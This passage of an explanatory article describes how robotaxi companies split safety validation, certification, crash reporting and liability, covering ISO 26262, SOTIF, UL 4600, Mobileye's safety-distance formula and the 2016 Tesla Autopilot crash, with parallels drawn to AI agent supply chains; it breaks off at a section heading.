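# How the self-driving car industry divides safety validation, crash reporting and liability, and what could carry over to AI agents

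## Which companies stand behind a self-driving car, and what has to be shown safe?

A self-driving car has a driving system, made up of hardware and software, that does all the driving within set conditions. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers order through an app and which arrive with nobody at the wheel. Alphabet's Waymo leads the business with roughly 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas, according to Gil's *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (2026).

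A self-driving car is usually the work of several companies. One writes the driving software, another builds the vehicle, and others may maintain the fleet or sell the rides. They have to settle, among themselves and with regulators, who shows that the car is safe, who reports its crashes and who pays when it hurts somebody. AI agents now involve a similar chain of companies, in which one trains a general-purpose model, a second turns it into an agent with tools and a third puts the agent to work. The car companies began dealing with these questions about ten years earlier.

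### The companies behind one robotaxi

The robotaxi that Lucid, Nuro and Uber are preparing for the San Francisco Bay Area divides the roles fairly clearly. Lucid, an electric carmaker, builds the vehicle, a large SUV. Nuro, a start-up, supplies the driving system. The onboard computer comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Nuro. Under the plan Lucid (2025) announced, Uber or outside fleet companies would own and operate the cars, and riders would order them only through Uber's app. In November 2026 the partners began testing on public roads without safety drivers, the employees who sit at the wheel ready to take over. Gil reported that the partners expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

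Each company knows different things about the car and can change different parts of it. A component maker such as Nvidia knows how its computer behaves under heat, vibration and heavy load, but has no particular reason to know what a given car did at a junction. It can fix the chip or the low-level software that ships with it.

Nuro, the software supplier, has reason to know how its software behaved, because recordings from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) let engineers reconstruct what the software detected and which path it chose. A new software release can change how every car in the fleet drives, but it can't make the brakes stronger.

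Lucid is responsible for the brakes, steering and power supply. It advertises redundant electrical and control systems, so that a backup remains if one part fails, which is important when there is no human driver to brake. Lucid also installs the self-driving hardware on its assembly line in Arizona. The car gets Nuro's self-driving software after it leaves the factory, when Uber commissions it.

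Uber is both the fleet operator and the ride-hailing platform. As fleet operator, it or a contractor will handle the cars day to day and can notice a cracked sensor cover or a worn tire. It can keep a car in the depot, but it cannot rewrite the driving software. Running the fleet also requires monitoring the cars remotely and helping any that get stuck, which a different firm may do. As the ride-hailing platform, Uber knows where riders want to go and what they complain about, and it can stop sending cars to an awkward pickup point. How much of this knowledge reaches the other companies depends largely on their contracts.

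Other services divide the same roles among companies differently. In Los Angeles, Volkswagen supplies an electric van, the ID. Buzz, while the Israeli company Mobileye is responsible for the software, hardware components and digital maps of its driving system, according to The Next Web's *Volkswagen’s MOIA and Uber begin testing self-driving ID. Buzz minibuses* (2026). Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA America runs the test program and has opened a facility with Uber for daily fleet operations (MOIA America, 2026). Mobileye (2025) announced a plan to use the same van and driving system in Oslo, but with a specialist operator, Holo, which would work with the city's public transport agency, Ruter.

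| Role | San Francisco Bay Area | Los Angeles | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker (main computer) | Nvidia | Mobileye | Mobileye |
| Software supplier | Nuro | Mobileye | Mobileye |
| Carmaker | Lucid | Volkswagen | Volkswagen |
| Fleet operator | Uber or its fleet partners | MOIA America and Uber | Holo |
| Ride-hailing platform or transport agency | Uber | Uber | Ruter |

The roles change less than the companies that fill them. Motional, which opened a driverless service on Uber's app in Las Vegas in December 2026, belongs to the carmaker Hyundai (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). In Madrid, by contrast, Uber and the software supplier WeRide plan to have a separate local operator, AVOMO, run the fleet (Monika, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*, 2026). Mobileye (2026) plans to run about 100 robotaxis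 of its own from 2027 while still supplying other companies. *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* (Herger, 2026) relayed a report in the German weekly *Der Spiegel* that Volkswagen plans to replace Mobileye with the British start-up Wayve, so the Volkswagen columns of the table may become outdated.

### Driver assistance, driving systems and their limits

Many cars on sale today can steer and brake for themselves on a highway but are not self-driving in the sense used here. The engineering body SAE International defines the usual scale, and the current version is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no sustained automation. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but a human must keep watching the road. From Level 3 upward the system does all of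 the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system never needs a human to take over within the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a human could.

The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not how well the system performs them, so a Level 4 system can still drive badly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, defines Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems whether or not a safety operator is on board. The Lucid cars therefore already had an automated driving system during the months when Nuro tested them with an employee at the wheel.

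A claim that a self-driving system is safe within set conditions depends heavily on what those conditions are. A system's operating conditions, which the industry calls its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and places engineers design it for. Regulators also set limits, which may differ from the designers' own. According to Electrek, Nuro's California permit for testing without a safety driver allows driving at any hour, but only in two counties, San Mateo and Santa Clara, and no faster than 45 mph. Test results from those streets would be weak evidence of how safely the same software would drive on a snowy night in Oslo.

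### Evidence that a driving system is safe

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to Lucid's announcement, Nuro will lead this work, using simulation, closed-course testing and supervised driving on public roads. The methods complement one another. A simulator can replay a child running out from between parked cars thousands of times, but its realism depends on how well the child, the car and the light are modeled. A closed course tests real tires and real braking, but the surprises are staged. Public roads add surprises that nobody thought to stage, though testers can rarely predict when they will happen.

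Counting miles is a slow way to show that a self-driving car is safe. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driving system caused exactly one death per 100 million miles on average, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−n/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, so a company would need roughly that many miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its system does better. Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. But after every substantial change to the software or the vehicle, it is unclear how far the earlier miles still count as evidence.

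Developers therefore tend to put several kinds of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets at up to 45 mph. Narrower claims support it, such as that the software detects pedestrians at night or that the car can stop if its main computer fails, and test results, analyses and assumptions support those. Nuro's safety case is meant to cover dozens of categories. This structure lets critics challenge a particular step. The weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it usually wants to conclude that the system is safe, so much depends on who reviews it and whether that reviewer can reject it.

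A safety case for a whole robotaxi also needs facts that its author must get from other companies. Nuro can test its own software, but a claim about stopping depends on Lucid's brakes, and a claim about clean sensors depends on whoever runs the depot. A customer and supplier can use an interface agreement to record who does which safety task.

### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

Certification is narrower than validation. It is a formal statement, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets stated requirements. In the United States, the maker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and sells them without prior federal approval of the design. NHTSA can later test vehicles, investigate suspected defects and order a recall. European countries use type approval, in which an authority examines the design and test results from sample vehicles and must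 approve the model before the maker can sell it.

Type approval requires an outside check before any harm occurs, but the maker may need another examination if a software update changes something the authority approved. Self-certification lets companies change their products faster but relies heavily on finding faults afterwards. The United States uses self-certification, though states can add their own requirements. The Next Web reported that MOIA America needs a deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and a ride-hailing permit from its Public Utilities Commission before it can collect fares in the state.

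Traditional vehicle standards mostly cover equipment, not how well the car is driven, no matter who certifies it. They were written for cars with human drivers, whose skill is checked through driving tests and licenses. The US brake standard for passenger cars, for example, includes a test in which a driver presses the pedal at 100 km/h (62 mph) and the car must stop within 70 meters. A self-driving car could pass this test every time and still hit a pedestrian because its software never applied the brakes. Newer rules, especially in Europe, do cover the driving system itself.

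Some of that equipment, such as mirrors and driver controls, makes little sense in a car that no human will drive. One American response was NHTSA's plan to expand its program of exemptions for automated vehicles that do not fully comply with the federal standards, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Exempting a car from the mirror requirement is separate from assessing how well it drives.

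When a car already sold is found to have a safety defect or to fail a standard, the manufacturer issues a recall, which means notifying the regulator and the owners and repairing the fault free of charge. A repair still counts as a recall if it is a software update sent over the mobile network. Waymo's first recall was a software repair. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet and then, in February 2024, filed a recall covering 444 vehicles, which put the defect on the public record. Waymo could write its own repair, but when several companies supply different parts of a self-driving car, the one that has to file the recall may need another to write the update.

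### Evidence, crash reports and payment

The companies behind a self-driving car can therefore divide three jobs: producing the evidence of safety, reporting crashes and paying for harm. Lucid's announcement assigns Nuro the lead on the safety case but does not assign crash reporting or payment for harm.

NHTSA has partly settled who must report crashes in the United States, and which ones. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Before the order, NHTSA had few sources of timely crash notices, and these were inconsistent across manufacturers. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* lists vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators among those covered, so a single crash can concern several companies. They will learn of it in different ways. For example, a passenger may complain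 to Uber, a depot worker may find the dent, and Nuro may have the sensor recording.

The company that pays for a crash may not be the one that could have prevented it. It may instead be the one with the insurance policy or the weaker bargaining position. One company can promise to bear another's losses, which is called an indemnity. This moves money among the companies, but it does not ordinarily take away the claim of a cyclist hit by a robotaxi, who has signed nothing with any of them.

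Safety validation, crash reporting and liability can fall to different companies for ordinary reasons. The split causes a problem when the operator doesn't share crash reports with the software supplier. Those reports are also evidence about safety, and without them the supplier may keep defending a safety case that events on the road have already undermined.

### Faults between parts that work

Any such division is hardest to apply when no part is broken. Suppose a software supplier measures a prototype's braking at 7 meters per second squared and writes its software for that figure, although the carmaker's specification promises only 6. The carmaker later switches to a different brake pad, and production cars brake at 6. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so from 45 mph it rises from about 29 meters to 34. Both distances would pass the 70-meter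 test. But the software now starts to brake about 5 meters too late, roughly the length of a car, even though the brakes meet their specification and the software works as its designers intended.

Two safety features can also interfere with each other. SAE International notes that vehicles at any level of automation may have separate crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and that a driving system's functions also include avoiding crashes. A carmaker may have tuned its emergency braking for an inattentive human driver. If the driving software then steers through a gap and the emergency braking registers this as an imminent collision, the car may brake hard mid-maneuver.

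Separate tests of each part would probably miss both problems. Somebody has to test the parts together, and again whenever either side changes something. In the brake example, the software supplier has to know about a new brake pad, even if the carmaker considers it a routine purchase.

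## How can a supplier vouch for a part of a car it does not control?

A supplier can vouch for its part only under stated conditions, and someone else has to check that the actual car meets them. Carmakers and suppliers mostly do this under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as an airbag that fires on an empty road.

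The standard is not law. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, notes that European vehicle approval does not depend on it. But most contracts with car electronics suppliers require compliance, and a German manufacturer may have to show in court that it followed the state of the art. ZVEI therefore advises companies to treat the standard as necessary.

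### From hazards down to requirements, and evidence back up

The carmaker usually starts, because it knows the whole vehicle. Its engineers define a function, such as automatic emergency braking, list the ways it could malfunction and work out what each malfunction would do in different driving situations. For each dangerous combination, they set a safety goal and give it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development has to be.

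*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that the level depends on the sum of three ratings. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries from 0 to 3, the car's exposure to the situation from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means that an average driver could hardly prevent the harm. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower or any rating is 0, ordinary quality management is enough.

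Suppose a driver assistance feature occasionally lets the car drift toward the next lane. A crash could kill someone (severity 3) and the car is often in such traffic (exposure 4), but an attentive driver can easily steer back (controllability 1). The total is 8, or ASIL B. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability score rises to 3 and the total to 10, or ASIL D. For this reason, Schildbach expects high levels for self-driving cars generally. The same steering component may therefore be good enough for driver assistance but fall short in a robotaxi.

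The carmaker then turns the goals into requirements and passes them down. In a guideline to the first edition, ISO (2012) used the airbag as an example. The hazard is an airbag that fires without a crash, and the safety goal is that it fires only in a crash that calls for it. To meet that goal, engineers might require a redundant way of detecting a collision. In hardware, this could mean two accelerometers facing in different directions and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag inflates. The company that makes one of the accelerometers may see only the hardware requirements.

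A requirement normally inherits the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) among the safety goals it serves. Engineers can lower the level by assigning the requirement to two redundant parts, provided each can meet it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements. This makes the parts cheaper to develop, but the safety claim then depends on their independence, which the supplier of either part can't establish alone.

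Suppliers send analyses, reviews and test results to the carmaker, which combines them into a safety case for the whole function. An assessor may examine a supplier's work on site, but under ISO's guideline that assessment has only a limited scope, because nobody can judge the function's safety before seeing all of it together. The carmaker appoints the final assessor, who recommends accepting the function, accepting it conditionally or rejecting it.

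The guideline makes an exception for a supplier that develops a whole function and also integrates it into the vehicle. That supplier takes over the carmaker's role. A company that writes robotaxi software could be in this position, so the partners need to settle early which of them is the integrator.

### What an interface agreement contains

The current edition of the standard, ISO (2018), makes the customer and supplier jointly responsible for complying with it. They record who does what in a Development Interface Agreement. The same rules apply at every level of the supply chain, so a camera maker may have one agreement with the carmaker and another with its own chip supplier. The customer must also evaluate beforehand whether the supplier can work to the required Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

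The standard lists eleven items for the agreement. *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), an Applied FuSa podcast episode for safety engineers, goes through each of them. The table groups the items and gives invented example entries for a camera supplier and a carmaker.

| What the companies settle | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Safety managers | One named person on each side |
| Tailoring of the standard | Which activities they will skip or change, and why this is safe |
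| Activities and responsibility for each | The supplier analyzes camera faults and the carmaker reviews the analysis |
| Documents and other information to share | The supplier sends test summaries but shows source code only on site |
| Hardware targets | The share of dangerous hardware faults that the camera must detect |
| Shared processes and tools | How to exchange requirements and protect trade secrets |
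| Safety validation | The carmaker tests the function in the finished vehicle |
| Assessments and audits | Who assesses the supplier, when the report is due and whether the carmaker's auditor may visit |

Timing causes much of the practical difficulty. A supplier can't derive its own requirements until the carmaker has finished the safety goals, yet each company works to its own schedule. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, by Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, describes an approach from Ford, where Frese works. The agreement between carmaker and supplier also fixes when each document is due, how mature it must be and how deeply the other side will review it, from a spot check to full approval. The paper reports that pilot projects in chassis electronics and driver assistance used the approach successfully.

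Applied FuSa complains that companies often reduce these agreements to a table of documents with a responsible party beside each one. Such a table leaves out the activities behind the documents and any information that isn't in a document. In the case of the changed brake pad, it could assign the brake test report to the carmaker without making anyone responsible for telling the software supplier about the new pad.

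### Parts that suppliers develop before they know the car

A supplier can sign an interface agreement only if it knows its customer. Chipmakers often don't, because they design one product for many vehicles. ISO 26262 lets them develop the part as a Safety Element out of Context, or out-of-context component, which means they imagine a plausible vehicle and develop the part for that.

According to ZVEI, the supplier then writes down assumed safety requirements, which are its guesses about what a vehicle will need from the part, and assumptions of use, which are the conditions the buyer has to meet. The supplier gives the buyer both in a safety manual, along with instructions for building the part into a larger system. The supplier's safety case shows that the part meets the assumed requirements if, and only if, the assumptions hold.

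The buyer must compare the assumed requirements with those it derived for the real vehicle, and check every assumption of use. If something does not match, either the part is unsuitable or the buyer must add its own safety measures. For example, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a chip safety manual, makes the company that integrates the chip responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions.

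Some of the supplier's claims are numbers that the buyer can add up. Schildbach gives the example of a computer whose safety manual specifies 3 random hardware failures per billion hours. The target for an ASIL D function is 10, which leaves 7 for the rest of the function's hardware. If the carmaker mounts the computer somewhere hotter than the manual allows, the figure of 3 is no longer justified.

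A supplier's assumptions about the car are harder to check than to list. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) found that ISO 26262 specifies which information the supplier must provide but lacks guidance on how to capture and validate the assumptions systematically. The paper proposes writing each claim as a contract, in which the part guarantees a behavior if its surroundings meet a condition. Some guarantees hold wherever the buyer may use the part, and others hold only under particular settings. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012) had already warned that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to divide responsibility along the supply chain.

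ZVEI warns that buyers may also easily overlook the work of integrating a part, including tests that the manual leaves to them. A generic part may have functions that the vehicle does not need, and the buyer has to make sure these stay inactive. A supplier has few ways to make a buyer follow the manual, and Mobileye and Tesla ended their partnership in 2016 after a dispute of this kind.

A buyer can't check an assumption that the supplier never wrote down. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) therefore recommends an explicit argument that the list of assumptions is complete, which a reviewer can challenge. Codethink's *Safety of software intensive systems from first principles*, a software company's white paper, calls the out-of-context approach "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems with complex software. This seems too strong for a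 chip, because the conditions that matter, such as temperature and voltage, are few and measurable. The objection is stronger for software that interprets camera images, where the relevant conditions include anything that might appear on a road.

### A worked example: the camera processor

Suppose a supplier sells a camera processor that detects obstacles and sends braking requests. The case and all its numbers are invented. The safety manual contains two main assumptions of use:

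- A separate check, based on radar, blocks hard braking unless the radar also detects an obstacle.
- The brakes react within 0.2 seconds of a request and then slow the car by at least 6 meters per second squared.

In the supplier's measurements, the processor sends its request within 0.15 seconds of an obstacle coming into view. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h, or 45 mph), the car covers 7 meters during the combined delay of 0.35 seconds and another 33 while braking. Adding a margin of 2 meters, the supplier claims the car will stop for an obstacle that comes into view 42 meters ahead.

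Faults in the processor also make it request hard braking for no reason about once every 10,000 hours. The supplier expects the radar check to block 99 of every 100 such requests, so it claims that the car will brake hard by mistake at most once per million hours. The supplier has developed the processor to ASIL B, assuming that the independent check meets the other half of an ASIL D requirement.

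A carmaker buys the processor and fits brakes that react in time, but to save the cost of a radar, it builds a check that relies on the processor's own list of obstacles. When a memory fault adds a nonexistent truck to that list, the check finds the truck there and lets the car brake.

| Supplier's claim | What it depends on | In this vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Request within 0.15 seconds | The processor | Survives |
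| Stop within 42 meters from 72 km/h | The processor, reaction time and brakes | Survives |
| At most one false hard braking per million hours | The independent check | Fails; the rate could be one per 10,000 hours |
| ASIL B is enough for the processor | The independent check | Fails |

A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would go from one false hard braking every 100 days to as many as one a day. The supplier's test results would all still be correct, and repeating the tests would not reveal the problem. The carmaker would have to fit the radar after all, or find a processor that can meet the whole ASIL D requirement.

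If the carmaker had kept the radar but chosen brakes that take 0.5 seconds to react, the stopping claim would have failed, though the claims about false braking would have still held. The car would need 46 meters to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 42 meters away at about 26 km/h (16 mph). In this case, the carmaker could make the stopping claim true again by limiting the car to 65 km/h (40 mph).

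### Harm without a malfunction

The same processor might brake for a shadow even when all its circuits and code work as designed. ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so this case falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

Engineers using ISO 21448 look for design weaknesses, such as a camera's limited ability to tell shadows from objects, and for conditions that make those weaknesses dangerous, such as a low sun. They try to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and to discover others.

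ISO 21448 has its own version of the out-of-context component. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the idea to a trajectory planner, the program that chooses a car's path and speed. The supplier documents the triggering conditions and weaknesses it has found, along with the assumptions of use, and the carmaker determines whether those assumptions hold in the whole vehicle. This gives the carmaker more information, but a camera supplier can list low sun without knowing how often cars on a given robotaxi route will face it, and the list will omit any condition the supplier has not discovered.

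### Learned software and frequent updates

ISO 26262 also assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do. They refine the requirements step by step, write code to meet them and then test each level against its requirements. But self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from examples. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so the training images partly replace a specification. Schildbach found the standard difficult to apply to self-driving cars partly because the number of requirements explodes and partly because it is hard to verify a safety goal for software built on machine learning.

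ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), it applies to any vehicle function, or part of one, that uses an AI model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, describes how the standards fit together. Engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 can cover without changes to the standard, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists further sources for those requirements, including weaknesses that appear in operation and a definition of the possible inputs. The developer must also manage its training data as part of the safety work.

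The AI developer still depends on the carmaker to work out limits, such as how often a network may miss a pedestrian at a given distance. If the carmaker has not done so, the developer has to assume a figure. Language models add further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) attempts a safety argument for a language model in a vehicle where a slow answer could delay the steering, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

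Updates are also awkward because, under ISO 26262, engineers analyze each change request and its effects before implementing it. That is manageable for a brake controller that rarely changes, but driving software changes often.

A supplier can keep up with software changes by analyzing only the part that changes. *Safety Management Workflows* describes how Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for a shared car software platform, analyzes the safety impact of each change on the module or component, not on the whole vehicle. The project could hardly analyze the vehicle, since it does not control its users' cars. Each carmaker then has to assess how the change affects its own vehicle, and has to repeat that work often when releases are frequent.

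ISO is revising ISO 26262 and says it put a draft of the part that governs interface agreements to a 12-week ballot on October 14, 2026. The consultancy Kugler Maag expects the third edition in 2027, with more guidance on machine learning and training data (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*).

### Safety cases for the whole driving system

Two newer documents start from the driving system as a whole. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organization UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but no particular tests or pass mark. It also contains long lists of topics the safety case must address, including hazards. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that developers must identify and document these hazards.

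UL 4600 deals with updates and unknown conditions through indicators that the company keeps measuring after release. If the safety case claims that the car detects pedestrians at 60 meters, but road data repeatedly show it detecting them only at 40, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. A supplier can prepare a separate safety case for a component, but the vehicle's safety case must then show that the component's assumptions hold in that vehicle.

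ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems once they are integrated into a vehicle. It has separate clauses on assumptions about things outside the driving system, on confirming those assumptions, and on changes during operation. Its examples of outside things include user training, instructions for firefighters and other first responders, and the organization of a robotaxi service. The assumptions therefore cover both vehicle parts, such as the brakes, and depot operations, which may be outside the control of both the software supplier and the carmaker. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

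Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long criticized how the industry argues for safety. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Michael Wagner argued that established methods rely on a human driver to handle many failures, and that testing alone can't make up for the driver's absence. They suggested pairing complex driving software with a simpler monitor that is developed to a high ASIL and can shut the software down. Koopman has also pressed companies to commit publicly to conforming to the standards, because US law does not require it.

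Koopman also argues, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), that self-driving cars are not safe enough just because they crash less than people do. Suppose human drivers would have killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and a robotaxi fleet over the same distance kills 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but the fleet has shifted risk onto pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it. A low total can also hide negligent driving in a particular situation, such as near stopped school buses.

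Eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Baidu and Intel, had taken the opposing position five years earlier in *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019). They aimed for a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving. They offered their methods as guidance, and explicitly not as a minimum standard, because the technology was still being developed. Companies have often defended this flexibility by arguing that early rules might lock in methods that later prove unsuitable, and that delay also does harm if human drivers are more dangerous than automated ones.

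The companies' paper itself builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the disagreement is less about methods than about what is sufficient and whether anyone can require it. Measuring total risk also corrects a weakness of the hazard-by-hazard approach. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly accepts the same risk for each hazard, however many hazards there are, so a car could meet every safety goal and still be too dangerous overall. But a crash rate is of limited use for dividing responsibility, because it describes the whole fleet and a camera supplier can't use it to determine whether its camera is good enough.

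### Safe driving by formula

Mobileye tried to define in advance how its driving software must behave toward other road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by its founder Amnon Shashua with Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shaked Shammah, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for keeping a distance, changing lanes, giving way and driving where visibility is poor. A car that follows these rules may still be in a crash but, by the model's definition, is not to blame for it.

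The best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance, *d*, behind another car:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* that of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the following car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time *t* and then brakes at no less than *b*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

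For example, if two cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the one in front might brake at 8 m/s² while the one behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s². The safe distance between them is then 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 meters.

The braking figure *b* is in effect an assumption about how the car will be used. If the carmaker's brakes, or a wet road, allow only 5 meters per second squared, the safe distance becomes 29 meters and a car that keeps 22 is too close. Koopman studied this problem with Beth Osyk and with Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They found that slopes, road surfaces and similar variations complicate the formula, and that allowing for the worst of them can force a car to leave very large gaps. They proposed dividing the operating conditions into smaller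 sets, each with its own values. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, which sets out the assumptions about other road users that such models must include but leaves the numerical values open.

A more basic objection is that the formula assumes correct perception. If the car in front is traveling at 15 meters per second and the camera measures 20, the software will calculate a safe distance of 22 meters when the correct distance is 33. If the camera misses the car altogether, the software won't calculate a safe distance at all.

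Mobileye treats perception as a separate problem and addresses it with two systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to support driving alone. If each made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other, both would do so in the same hour once in 100 million hours. As with the camera processor and its radar check, the calculation depends on the two systems failing independently, but heavy snow can impair cameras and lidar at the same time.

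## What happened when a customer went beyond the supplier's limits?

Tesla let drivers use a Mobileye camera system in ways that Mobileye says it had warned against, and Uber switched off the emergency braking that came with its Volvo test cars. A person died in each case, and suppliers then publicly distanced themselves from what their customers had done. The fullest accounts of the two crashes come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes. It can't order those changes and doesn't assign legal blame.

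### What Mobileye supplied and what Tesla added

Tesla released Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, in October 2015. Mobileye supplied the EyeQ3 processor, which analyzed images from a forward-facing camera. According to CarExpert, an Australian car site, Mobileye provided some of the basic processing hardware and the foundational neural networks.

Tesla combined the camera's output with radar and map data in a system that steered and braked the car. Tesla also decided when a driver could switch Autopilot on, how fast the car could then go and how long the driver's hands could stay off the wheel.

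The Drive reported that Mobileye's system was not designed to deal with vehicles crossing in front of the car. Mobileye said it did not know whether Tesla had modified the system. The limitation on crossing traffic was normal at the time. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, none said that its automatic emergency braking in cars up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic.

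### The Florida crash

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was traveling east in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off its roof and killed Brown.

The truck driver should have yielded, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Brown's last recorded action, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car's data contain no sign that any of its systems detected the truck.

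Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car registered Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, and once went nearly six minutes without registering them. It displayed a message seven times telling him to hold the wheel, and followed it with a chime six of those times. Touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence.

### Limits in the software and limits in the manual

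The NTSB divided Tesla's limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the software enforced, and soft constraints, which were only instructions to the driver.

| Limit | How Tesla applied it in Brown's car |
|---|---|
| Seat belt fastened | Autopilot would not start without it |
| Maximum speed | The software capped the cruising speed, at 45 mph if it could not detect the speed limit |
| Hands on the wheel | The manual required this at all times, but above 45 mph the first warning came only after one to five minutes |
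| Only highways with entry and exit ramps | Manual only |
| No city streets, cyclists or pedestrians | Manual only |

Brown was outside the fourth limit because the road had junctions and private driveways. Tesla's software already used map data to classify roads and set Autopilot's maximum speed. It allowed only 5 mph above the speed limit on the undivided road Brown had taken earlier, but up to 90 mph on the divided highway where he crashed. It did not use the type of road to decide whether Autopilot could be on.

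The manual was also unclear. One passage restricted automatic steering to "highways and limited-access roads", and Christopher Hart, a board member, pointed out that Brown's road was arguably a highway. Hart added that very few owners read the manual.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system where Tesla advised against it. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that safeguards to keep Autopilot off certain roads "were lacking", according to the workplace safety magazine ISHN.

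NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The two conclusions are compatible because NHTSA found that the systems had performed as designed, while the NTSB criticized what the design allowed.

Tesla defended Autopilot's overall record by saying that this was the first known death in 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one per 60 million miles for all driving worldwide. But a rate based on one death is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The comparison is also uneven because Tesla meant Autopilot for highways, which tend to have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

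### Two accounts of the split

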